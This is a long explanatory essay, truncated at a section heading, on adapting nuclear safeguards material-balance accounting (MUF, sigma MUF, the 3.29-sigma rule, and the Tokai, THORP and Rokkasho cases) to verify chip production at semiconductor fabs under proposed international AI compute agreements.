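# Material-balance accounting for semiconductor fabs, modelled on nuclear safeguards

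## What a fab account would have to detect

Material-balance accounting is a way of checking whether material has gone missing from a plant. An inspector takes the plant's stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock at the end. Nuclear inspectors use this method for uranium and plutonium. They call any difference "material unaccounted for" and check whether measurement error could explain it. The same method might work on a semiconductor fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, if governments ever agreed to limit artificial intelligence by limiting the chips it runs on.

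Inspectors would look for diversion, which is the undeclared removal or use of material, wafers or chips that the agreement requires the operator to declare. The operator might make more chips than it reports, or send some of its supplies to an undeclared second fab. Whether inspectors could detect either from the accounts depends on what a fab consumes and how much of it they can still find afterwards.

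### How a chip is made

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that advanced fabs typically use wafers 300 mm across. Wafer makers grow the silicon in furnaces, slice it and polish it. The fab buys the bare wafers and builds circuits on their surface, layer by layer. A bare wafer entering this process is called a "wafer start".

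Each layer takes a cycle of steps:

1. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer: an insulator, a metal or a semiconductor.
2. Another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical.
3. A lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto the resist through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for that one layer, much as a stencil would. (The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV, and bounce it off the mask instead.)
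4. A developer dissolves part of the resist and leaves a pattern of gaps.
5. Etching removes the film under the gaps.
6. The fab strips off the remaining resist and cleans the wafer.

Between cycles the fab implants small amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts, and polishes the surface flat with a chemical slurry. It repeats the cycle to form the transistors and then the metal wiring above them, until the wafer has gone through hundreds of steps. A "wafer pass" is one wafer going through one step, and a "wafer out" is a finished wafer leaving the sequence. Finished wafers usually go to a different facility, which cuts them into chips, tests the chips and packages the ones that work. The yield is the share of chips that work. AI processors get their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips from another production line, during packaging.

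Fabs run monitor wafers to test or condition their equipment. These wafers use up silicon, resist and gas but never become products.

The four inputs that matter most for an account meet quite different fates.

| Input | What it does | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Carry the circuits | Leave as the product, apart from scrap and monitor wafers |
| Photoresist | Transfers the pattern and shields parts of the film from etching | Used up; the fab spins off or strips away nearly all of it |
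| Process gases | Supply material for films, etch them, clean the machines | Mostly used up; some atoms stay in the films and the rest leave as exhaust |
| Masks | Hold the pattern for one layer each | Reused on wafer after wafer |

An inspector can count wafers and masks one at a time and check their serial numbers, which makes an item account possible. Resist and gas can be counted this way only while they are in sealed containers. Once the fab has used them, the inspector can only keep a consumption account, which compares the amount gone from stock with the amount the declared production should have needed. From this comparison, the inspector can't tell whether a missing litre of resist went down the drain or was taken off the site.

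### Why an agreement would count chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips at a time, so several proposals for restraining AI would regulate the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. It would also require every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility.

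The limit is 16 H100s because, at half their theoretical speed, they need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A violator with 1,600 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a week, on the idealised assumption that the larger cluster runs just as efficiently. At an assumed 30 working chips per wafer, 1,600 chips would take only 54 wafers.

Inspectors could instead look for the buildings where hidden chips run, but small ones are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites and other methods can mostly find a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to conceal it. A facility of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. The paper also cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of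 the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, but still put the number unaccounted for at around a million.

For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would track chips from manufacture onwards. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips, and developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many sites. By contrast, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments should protect this concentration because it leaves fewer places to monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what chips in data centres are doing, but it also includes the chips'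 chain of custody among the ways to rule out hidden clusters.

All of these schemes depend on the first entry in the register. If a fab under-reports its output, the missing chips never enter the register, and inspectors who later check chips against it will find nothing wrong.

### What the proposals ask of fabs

Early proposals focused mainly on a fab's capacity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested that inspectors could use a fab's floor area, or its number of lithography machines, to put an upper bound on the chips it could make. Such a bound is easy to obtain but loose. If a fab's machines could process 50,000 wafers a month and the operator declared 42,000 (both figures assumed), the operator could process another 8,000 undeclared wafers a month without exceeding the bound.

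Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already gone into more detail, in an appendix that adapts nuclear methods to chips. Baker distinguishes three ways to produce AI chips in secret and matches checks to each:

- An operator could declare its machines truthfully and under-report what they make. Inspectors could put instruments on the machines or their power supply, watch the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of manufacturing materials, and keep a permanent watch on everything that leaves the site.
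- An operator could install undeclared machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors could search for them, compare the building with its declared plans to find secret rooms, and again monitor procurement and the gates.
- A state could build an undeclared fab. Here Baker relies on satellites and other national intelligence, on the sales records of fab suppliers, and on challenge inspections of suspect sites.

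Manufacturing materials appear under all three headings, though Baker gives no quantities for any of them. Baker rates the instruments on the machines as the highly reliable check for under-reported production, meaning they have at least a 90% chance of detecting it. Procurement monitoring is a supporting layer. Baker comes closer to a consumption account when remarking, in the cost estimates, that inspectors might verify production without interrupting it by monitoring what goes into the machines and what comes out.

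Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. They also propose inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs, which would include "inventory audits", and think this is feasible in under a year. They do not specify what the auditors would count or how large a shortfall should cause concern. They are unsure whether any raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to future work.

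That doubt applies strongly to tracking materials around the world, because the same silicon and resist go into phone chips. It applies less inside a single fab, where the question is whether the fab's consumption fits the number of wafers it reports, whatever those wafers carry. A material account on its own is therefore a poor guide to what kind of chip the fab made. The account may still balance if an operator declares AI wafers as phone wafers, or declares every chip and sells some to a false customer.

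The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closest to giving such an account a legal basis. Its Article VI would require monitoring of chip production facilities and "key inputs to chip production". Inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared cluster. Where tracking is not feasible, production would stop until it is. The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made in a year, which would give inspectors a definite figure to check. But the article leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written, and the only key input named in its notes is the EUV lithography machine, which a fab keeps for years.

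*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names silicon wafers as a material to restrict and suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that they stay under a maximum number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have monitors examine chip designs and take finished chips apart, which would reveal how powerful the chips are but very little about how many exist. In Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison of eight proposals, six include some form of production tracking, three include fab inspections and two include production caps. The comparison has no category for an account of fab materials.

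The published work appears to go no further than listing procurement, inventories and key inputs as things to watch. It does not give the amount of resist, gas or silicon a given output should require, how much that amount varies in a compliant fab, or how large a discrepancy would justify an accusation. Anyone who wants to test the idea has to start from engineering data and fill the gaps with assumptions.

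### Two kinds of diversion

Baker classifies the three routes by where the chips come from. For materials accounting, it makes more sense to classify them by what leaves a discrepancy in the records, which gives two cases.

In the first, the operator runs extra wafers inside the declared fab, on declared or undeclared machines. Each extra wafer needs a blank silicon disc, a coat of resist for every patterned layer, gas for the depositions and etches, and an exposure through every mask in the set. If a fab runs 1% more wafers than it declares, its use of silicon, resist and gas each rises by about 1%, assuming the extra wafers follow the same process as the declared ones. Masks are a partial exception, because extra wafers of an existing design need more exposures but no new masks, whereas a secret design needs its own mask set. A 1% gap in any one material could easily be lost in ordinary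 waste, but the operator would have to explain gaps in all of them at once, and a leaking resist pump, for example, would not account for missing silicon.

In the second case, the declared fab passes inputs to a hidden one, but it may pass only some kinds. A hidden fab that can buy blank wafers on the open market might lack only the resist for EUV lithography. The declared fab's wafer and gas accounts would then balance. The loss would show up only in the resist account, which would therefore have to be much more precise.

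Both cases show a gap in procurement monitoring as Baker describes it. It checks for undeclared purchases, but an operator could order too much resist, declare every bottle, and write off the surplus as waste. Only comparing purchases with production would reveal this.

A hidden fab that buys everything directly from suppliers would not appear in a declared fab's accounts. Nuclear safeguards have had the same gap. Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, but the same system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. For now, the gap may matter less for chips than it did for uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to change if weaker chips, or fewer of them,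 become enough for a dangerous system. Until then, extra wafers in a declared fab are the more likely problem.

A declared fab can also be hard to separate from a hidden one. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes two fabs of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that share an automated overhead track, which carries wafers between the buildings. The fabs operate as one continuous cleanroom, but US export controls treat them as separate sites, and only one is on the government's list of restricted entities. Half-finished wafers could move between two such buildings without any transfer of resist or gas, so inspectors would have to cover both fabs in one account or count every wafer on the track.

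## Material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not taking uranium or plutonium from them to make bombs. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) ranks accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure and treats seals, cameras and similar controls as complements. Inspectors have used the method for decades, but at the largest plants it has fallen well short of the IAEA's goals. Much of the shortfall comes from the arithmetic of measurement error, which would be the same in a fab.

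### The balance equation

Each account covers a material balance area, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its safeguards glossary as an area where inspectors can determine how much nuclear material each transfer carries in or out, and how much is inside whenever they need to know. The area may be a whole plant, part of one, or several sites together. Key measurement points are places where the material is in a measurable form, such as a tank with a depth gauge or a weighing station by the loading door. The balance period runs from one stocktaking, or physical inventory, to the next and usually lasts a year at a large plant.

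Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA should base the size of each material balance area on how accurately it can establish the balance there. It should also use seals and cameras to help confirm that no material bypasses the measurement points. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, and chipmakers would probably want the same for steps that use their most valuable recipes.

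At the end of each period, the operator calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases. These are mostly receipts, but a reactor also creates plutonium, which counts as an increase.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments, measured waste and losses through radioactive decay.
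- PE is the physical inventory at the end.

The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount the plant should hold. MUF is positive for an apparent loss and negative for an apparent gain.

In this example, which uses assumed numbers, a small reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium as an oxide powder. It starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg in 100 tankfuls of solution, and ships 790 kg in 100 cans of powder. The book inventory is 50 + 800 − 790 = 60 kg. At the end of the year, staff find 57 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

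The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in other uranium. These amounts allow for waste during manufacture, so they differ from the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction.

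The missing 3 kg is less than half a significant quantity. The cause could be theft, a spill, powder stuck in a pipe, or a tank gauge that reads slightly high.

### Counted and measured material

How seriously to take a gap depends on how the plant arrived at its numbers. The IAEA distinguishes items, which are individually identifiable units such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, from bulk material such as liquid, gas or powder. In an area that holds only items, MUF should be zero. If a store should hold 400 fuel assemblies and inspectors find 399, measurement error cannot explain the difference. Either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing, and the IAEA investigates in both cases.

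Inspectors expect a non-zero MUF where a plant handles powders and liquids, partly because instruments are imperfect. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) states that only counting is completely accurate. Powder also clings to equipment and solution stays behind in pipes, where the stocktakers may miss it or have to estimate it. The IAEA therefore applies its statistical tests of MUF only to bulk areas.

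The IAEA treats uranium fuel pellets as bulk material until the operator loads them into fuel rods. The pellets could be counted, but a plant makes them in huge numbers without giving each an identity. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies and also measure a sample of them, since an operator could replace an assembly with a dummy without changing the count.

An operator who diverts bulk material may not need to falsify anything. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for a case in which the operator removes material, keeps truthful records, and lets the loss appear as MUF, hoping that inspectors will attribute it to measurement error. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a MUF measurement error alone could produce.

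### How measurement errors add up

The standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce is called sigma MUF. Its calculation starts with a model of a single measurement, which Shoman gives as:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error, which changes with each measurement. If a technician weighs the same can ten times, the random errors scatter above and below zero and largely cancel in the average. The systematic error, s, stays the same from one measurement to the next, usually until someone recalibrates the instrument. A scale that reads 0.1% too high will do so for every can, and repeated weighing won't reveal it.

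The IAEA publishes estimates of both. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the errors that a typical plant laboratory or inspector should be able to achieve under normal working conditions. Its analysts start from a database of more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector each measured the same material, and outside experts then review the figures. The values are goals rather than legal requirements. Each is a relative standard deviation for a single measurement:

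| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Mass on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Volume in the main measuring tank of a large new plant | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Volume in the main measuring tank of an older plant | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Density of solution in a main measuring tank | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Taking a sample of dissolved spent fuel | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Plutonium content of that sample, by mass spectrometry | 0.2% | 0.2% |
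| Taking a sample of plutonium oxide | 0.1% | No value set |
| Plutonium content of oxide, by titration | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Taking a sample of highly radioactive liquid waste | 5% | 5% |
| Plutonium content of dilute waste, by alpha spectrometry | 7% | 7% |
| Taking a sample of impure plutonium-uranium scrap | 10% | No value set |

Weighing clean material on a balance is hundreds of times more precise than sampling dirty scrap. The difference comes mainly from the material, because a spoonful of scrap with varied contents may not represent the whole batch the way a spoonful of well-mixed solution represents the whole tank.

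To find the amount of plutonium in a tank, the operator multiplies the volume by the density and by the plutonium content of a sample. The relative error of the product is the square root of the sum of the squares of the factors' relative errors. For a new plant, the target values give a random error of √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.37% per tankful and a systematic error of 0.30%. For a can of oxide, they give a random error of 0.18% and a systematic error of 0.15%.

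Next come the totals for the year. If N batches each contain m kilograms, then:

- Random error of the total = m × r × √N. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to N × (m × r)², and the standard deviation is the square root of that.
- Systematic error of the total = m × s × N. Every batch is wrong by the same fraction, so the total is too.

In these formulas, r and s are the standard deviations of the two errors. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) stresses that analysts must estimate the two kinds separately because they propagate differently. If a laboratory reports only a single combined uncertainty for each sample, an inspector cannot calculate the uncertainty of a year's total from it.

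The opening and closing stocks need slightly different treatment. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives the full formula for sigma MUF, which includes a correction for instruments that nobody has recalibrated between the two stocktakings. If a gauge reads 1% high at both, most of the error disappears when the operator subtracts one stock from the other. Only 1% of the change in stock remains. (Sandia's formula treats each stream's total as one measurement. The calculation here splits it into batches, to show how the random part shrinks.)

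For the example plant, assume that the stock figures have a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 1%, and that calibrations last all year. The contributions are:

| Term | Amount | Random part | Systematic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, 100 batches of 8 kg | 800 kg | 0.30 kg | 2.40 kg |
| Shipments, 100 cans of 7.9 kg | 790 kg | 0.14 kg | 1.19 kg |
| Opening stock | 50 kg | 0.50 kg | Combined with closing stock |
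| Closing stock | 57 kg | 0.57 kg | 0.07 kg for both stocks |

Squaring the seven contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives a sigma MUF of 2.8 kg. The 3 kg gap is therefore about what this plant should expect from measurement error.

Most of the 2.8 kg comes from systematic error. Without it, sigma MUF would be 0.8 kg. Systematic error makes up a larger share of the total as the plant grows. If the plant handled ten times as many batches of the same size, the random error on receipts would rise from 0.30 kg to 0.94 kg, while the systematic error would rise from 2.4 kg to 24 kg. The random error would shrink as a share of throughput, but the systematic error would stay at 0.3%. A large plant therefore gains very little from repeating the measurements on each batch.

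Frequent recalibration helps more. If the example plant recalibrated its input instruments every month, and each calibration had an independent error, the systematic error on receipts would fall from 2.4 kg to 2.4/√12 = 0.7 kg. However, a plant that always calibrates against the same flawed reference sample will reproduce the same error. The IAEA separates short-term systematic errors, which change within the period, from long-term ones, which last throughout it.

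There may also be errors that nobody has identified. When actual measurements scatter more widely than an analysis of the instrument predicts, Bonner and colleagues call the excess "dark uncertainty". It tends to be large when inspectors bring a detector into a plant with changing conditions, or when the objects they measure differ from those they used for calibration. The IAEA can detect it because it has decades of paired measurements to compare with the predictions. Inspectors at a fab would at first have no such measurements.

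### The 3.29 sigma rule

Sigma MUF becomes a test once the inspector chooses an alarm threshold. Assume that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the inspector is looking only for losses. (This makes the test one-sided.) The detectable diversion then follows in three steps:

1. If nobody has taken anything, MUF varies around zero with standard deviation sigma. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time. An alarm threshold of 1.645 sigma therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.
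2. If somebody has taken an amount D, the whole curve shifts, and MUF varies around D instead. The chance of an alarm is the chance that this shifted value exceeds 1.645 sigma.
3. For that chance to be 95%, D must be another 1.645 sigma above the threshold. So D = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma.

In the example plant, the threshold is 4.6 kg and the detectable diversion is 9.2 kg. The 3 kg gap is below the threshold, so it would not trigger an alarm. Although the plant is modest and has good instruments, the inspector has slightly less than a 95% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity.

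The test may still catch smaller diversions. If the operator took 4.6 kg, MUF would be equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the chance of detection would be 50%. For 2.8 kg, it would be 26%. A state that strongly fears exposure might not accept even that risk, so 3.29 sigma is not necessarily the amount an operator can take safely.

Inspectors can choose other values for the two probabilities. The IAEA gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate. This rate raises the threshold to 2.33 sigma and the detectable diversion to 3.97 sigma, or 11.1 kg at the example plant. To detect smaller losses without more false alarms or missed diversions, inspectors have to reduce sigma.

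### Rokkasho on paper

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how well accounting would work there. Edwin Lyman, a critic of reprocessing safeguards who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, summarises that calculation and reviews the following 15 years in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005).

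Miller used a formula that the IAEA had used to decide what it could expect from accountancy, E = 3.29 × δ × A, where E is the smallest loss the account should detect, δ is the relative error of the balance, and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through between stocktakings. With an error of 1% and one stocktaking a year, E was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

This implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a sigma MUF of 75 kg. One significant quantity, 8 kg, is about 0.1% of that throughput and a tenth of the measurement error. If the operator took that much over a year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from the balance.

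The IAEA's detection goals also include a time limit. According to Lyman, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within one month, because a prepared state could soon turn the material into weapon parts (in one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, by the IAEA's estimate). An annual balance could miss the one-month deadline by most of a year even if its measurements were perfect.

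Miller's 1% was the IAEA's standard figure for reprocessing plants, and its glossary still lists it. Putting the figures for various facilities into the same formula gives the amount of plutonium that each could handle per balance before a loss of 8 kg became too small to detect reliably:

| Facility | Expected error of the balance | Largest amount of plutonium per balance |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium fuel factory | 0.5% | 486 kg |
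| Plutonium reprocessing plant | 1% | 243 kg |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg |
| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg |

Rokkasho's design throughput is about 31 times the limit for its type.

Lyman takes the unchanged 1% as perhaps the best sign that measurements had barely improved since 1990. This is weak evidence, because the figure could have stayed the same even if measurements had improved. The IAEA says that it set these figures in the 1970s and has never revised them, and that they reflect what operators could achieve several decades ago.

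As a rough check using the newer target values, applying the errors from the example plant to 7,500 kg a year gives a sigma MUF of about 25 kg and a detectable diversion of about 83 kg. That is about a third of Miller's figure but still about ten significant quantities. The estimate is optimistic because it leaves out plutonium in waste and equipment, which is the hardest to measure. However, it also assumes that every systematic error lasts all year, and frequent recalibration could lower it. Better instruments have probably narrowed the gap since 1990, but an annual balance at a plant this size would still miss the 8 kg goal by a wide margin.

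Lyman also suggests tolerating more false alarms, as travellers have done at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001. With Miller's sigma of 75 kg, however, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% would reduce the detectable diversion only from 246 kg to 186 kg. A false alarm at a reprocessing plant could also lead to a shutdown and a dispute with a government, rather than the few minutes' delay it causes at an airport.

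The IAEA once acknowledged the problem openly through its "accountancy verification goal", under which inspectors had to detect only as much as the instruments at a given plant allowed. According to Lyman, the term was gone from the IAEA's criteria by 1991. Some saw this as a return to stricter standards, but Lyman thinks it may equally have hidden how poorly the method performed.

### Gaps at Tokai and THORP

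Miller's figures are for a plant where measurement error is the only source of MUF. Most of the large gaps that Lyman reviewed at working plants had other causes, which operators needed years to establish.

A factory at Tokai, also in Japan, began making reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides in 1988. Powder stuck to surfaces and collected in crevices inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. By 1994, the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities. The operator, PNC, believed the material was still inside the equipment and had built a detector system with the Los Alamos laboratory to measure it in place. But the system had an uncertainty of about 15%, or about 10 kg on 69 kg. Even if the detectors found all 69 kg, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that someone had taken enough plutonium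 for a bomb.

The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and recover the powder for proper analysis. PNC resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the gap public in 1994. The company then shut the plant, cleaned out the old gloveboxes and installed new ones, which cost $100 million. In November 1996, it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the material had been in the plant all along, but nobody could tell from the account whether the plutonium was stuck to the glovebox walls or had left the building.

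This kind of gap grows in one direction for as long as residue builds up, unlike the errors in sigma MUF, which vary around zero. An inspector who compares MUF with measurement error alone will therefore eventually get an alarm at a plant where no material has been diverted. Accounting for a fab would have the same problem, because material can collect in its pipes, tanks and process chambers.

Scrap caused another dispute at Tokai. Decades of fuel research had left scrap containing between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of the scrap was so impure that measurements were uncertain by 10 to 50%. For 150 kg of plutonium and an error of only 10%, sigma is 15 kg and the detectable diversion is 49 kg, or six significant quantities. Because no available instrument could measure the impure scrap well enough, the IAEA wanted PNC to purify it chemically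 so that a small sample would represent the whole. It announced a five-year programme for this in 1998.

Tokai's reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977, had a larger gap. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had received 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than the reactors had supposedly sent. This was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. The IAEA calls such a gap a shipper/receiver difference. The shipped amount was an estimate of the plutonium in the spent fuel and the received amount was a measurement, so the gap included any error in the estimate as well as any real loss.

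A few months later, Japan revised the figure to 59 kg and explained the rest as follows:

- 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste.
- 29 kg had decayed into americium-241.
- 12 kg remained in the metal cladding of the fuel.

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, and the IAEA's target values support this doubt, at least for the waste. For highly radioactive liquid waste, the systematic errors of sampling (5%) and alpha spectrometry (7%) combine to 8.6%. For 106 kg, that is an error of 9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The decay figure is easier to defend because plutonium-241 has a well-known half-life of about 14 years, though the calculation also depends on how much of that isotope the fuel contained at the start.

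The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the plant's lifetime throughput, which is within the error the IAEA expects of a reprocessing balance. But it is also more than seven significant quantities, which is enough for several bombs.

Lyman considers THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the most damaging case. In February 2005, an audit of Sellafield reported a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg. The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), replied that the figure did not mean anyone had removed material, and described THORP's accounting system as the most advanced in the world. In May, the public learned that a pipe feeding one of the plant's two main measuring tanks had been leaking for months. The leak had released about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing 19 tonnes of uranium and an estimated 190 kg of plutonium.

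Nobody noticed the loss for eight months. BNFL's safeguards department found the first warning, an unusual shipper/receiver difference, in March 2005, and it took another month to confirm a leak. Euratom, the European safeguards authority, had access to the operator's data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the loss any sooner.

Lyman acknowledges that the accountants found the leak before the plant's safety instruments did. Several of those instruments were broken. The method detected a real, undeclared loss of 190 kg, but it took eight months. The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss less than a twentieth as large within one month. The position of the leak may have contributed to the delay. Solution that escaped from the feed pipe never reached the measuring tank, so it was missing from the measurement that was compared with the reactors'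 estimates. The history of Tokai suggests that those estimates can be wrong by a few per cent.

In its review, BNFL said its accounting system was meant to produce overall balances and was not designed to track material in near real time. It recommended a separate tracking system to detect leaks and misdirected material quickly. Lyman points out that in 2001 BNFL and Euratom officials had jointly described near-real-time accounting at THORP as "fully operational".

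Lyman reports no evidence that anyone diverted plutonium in any of these cases. The cases are evidence of how long it takes to explain a gap, even when the government cooperates and the location is known. Something similar happened in France, where Euratom reported an unacceptable plutonium MUF at the Cadarache fuel plant in 2002. News that Euratom had accepted the operator's explanation emerged only in 2004.

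### What inspectors add to the account

The IAEA supplements the annual balance with seals and cameras, which reduce the amount of material that inspectors need to measure again. Once an operator has measured a can of plutonium oxide and an inspector has sealed it, the can becomes an item. At the next stocktaking, the inspector checks its seal and number, and the original measurement still stands. Cameras can monitor the doors and transfer routes through which a diverter would have to move material. These measures could detect the removal of 8 kg, which would be far too small to see in a balance of 7,500 kg. However, a camera cannot measure the plutonium in a pipe, and the IAEA lists tampering with seals and cameras among the ways to conceal a diversion.

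Inspectors can also close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator continuously updates a record of the material in each piece of equipment and estimates the amounts it cannot measure. Less material passes through the plant in a shorter period, so sigma is smaller. If inspectors could close Rokkasho's balance every week with the same 1% error, about 144 kg would pass through between balances and the detectable diversion would be 4.7 kg. Miller likewise found that weekly inventories would reveal the sudden loss of a significant quantity.

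Lyman objects that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent inventories would leave the operator no time for anything else. Near-real-time accountancy therefore has to rely on estimates of material still moving through the process, and these estimates have larger errors. Sandia National Laboratories notes that more frequent balances also do not improve detection when a diverter spreads the loss over many periods.

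The IAEA's broadest response is to assess each state as a whole, which it began doing in the 1990s after secret nuclear activities were discovered in states whose declared plants were under safeguards. Its analysts map the paths by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. For example, a state could divert spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant, and turn the plutonium into metal somewhere else. Each step gives inspectors another chance to detect the effort, including steps far from the plant where the material went missing. A 1997 agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets the IAEA visit more places and demand more information in states that accept it.

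When the IAEA concludes that all nuclear material in such a state remains in peaceful use, it may inspect some plants less intensively. Lyman regards this as a mistake. The IAEA's own head of safeguards had conceded that the additional powers could not guarantee that inspectors would find every secret facility. That risk gives inspectors more reason to know whether plutonium is leaving declared plants. Lyman adds that a terrorist group might need only a small amount of stolen plutonium and would have no national programme for analysts to find.

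Both positions have some merit. The state-wide approach is suited to monitoring a government that would need several secret facilities to use the material it diverted. It offers less protection when the material is almost ready for use, as separated plutonium is. A finished AI processor is even closer to usable, because it needs only a server and electricity.

Rokkasho was supposed to bring all these measures together. A large international effort has developed its safeguards since the early 1990s, and Lyman considers the system the state of the art. Its developers credited their success above all to open cooperation between the IAEA, Japan and the operator. Lyman sees this as a reason for caution, because safeguards matter most where the state does not cooperate. The IAEA also shares an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own, which creates an opportunity for tampering.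 As of 2005, Lyman had seen no report claiming that the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

Rokkasho was undergoing start-up tests when Lyman wrote, and more than two decades later that system has still not been tested in full commercial operation. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026), a Japan Times article reposted by nuclear-news, reported in September 2026 that the plant's completion had been repeatedly postponed and that Japan's reprocessing policy lacked a clear way forward. Miller's 246 kg and the lower estimate from newer target values are both still predictions, because no one has yet had to close a balance on a full year of Rokkasho's planned output.

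## Counted items and consumed materials

Reprocessing doesn't consume plutonium, so the operator can measure it again when it leaves the plant. Inspectors could account for a fab's wafers and masks in much the same way. But most resist and process gas is gone after use, so an inspector has to calculate how much the fab should have used, and that calculation has its own error.

### Wafers and masks

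The IAEA calls a plant an "item facility" if all its nuclear material stays in identifiable units that nobody alters on site. Fuel stores and most reactors qualify. Masks fit this description well. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), they carry barcodes and identification numbers. An inspector could therefore list every mask in a fab and look for each one at the next stocktaking.

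A wafer is a less obvious item because the fab alters it at every step, but it remains one countable disc until someone cuts it up. The item account is therefore simple:

missing items = (opening count + receipts − shipments − recorded scrap) − closing count

As in a store of fuel assemblies, the difference between the recorded and physical counts should be zero. Fabs split and merge batches of wafers, which could confuse the count. Nuclear operators also split and merge batches, and report this as "rebatching". They enter a decrease in one batch and a matching increase in another at the same time, so the total stays the same.

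Bottles of resist and cylinders of gas are also items until somebody opens them. Inspectors who accept the volume printed on a sealed bottle are relying on the supplier's filling machine. IAEA reports have a code, "labelled", for figures that were measured at another site and not remeasured since.

### Why the finished chip does not show what was used

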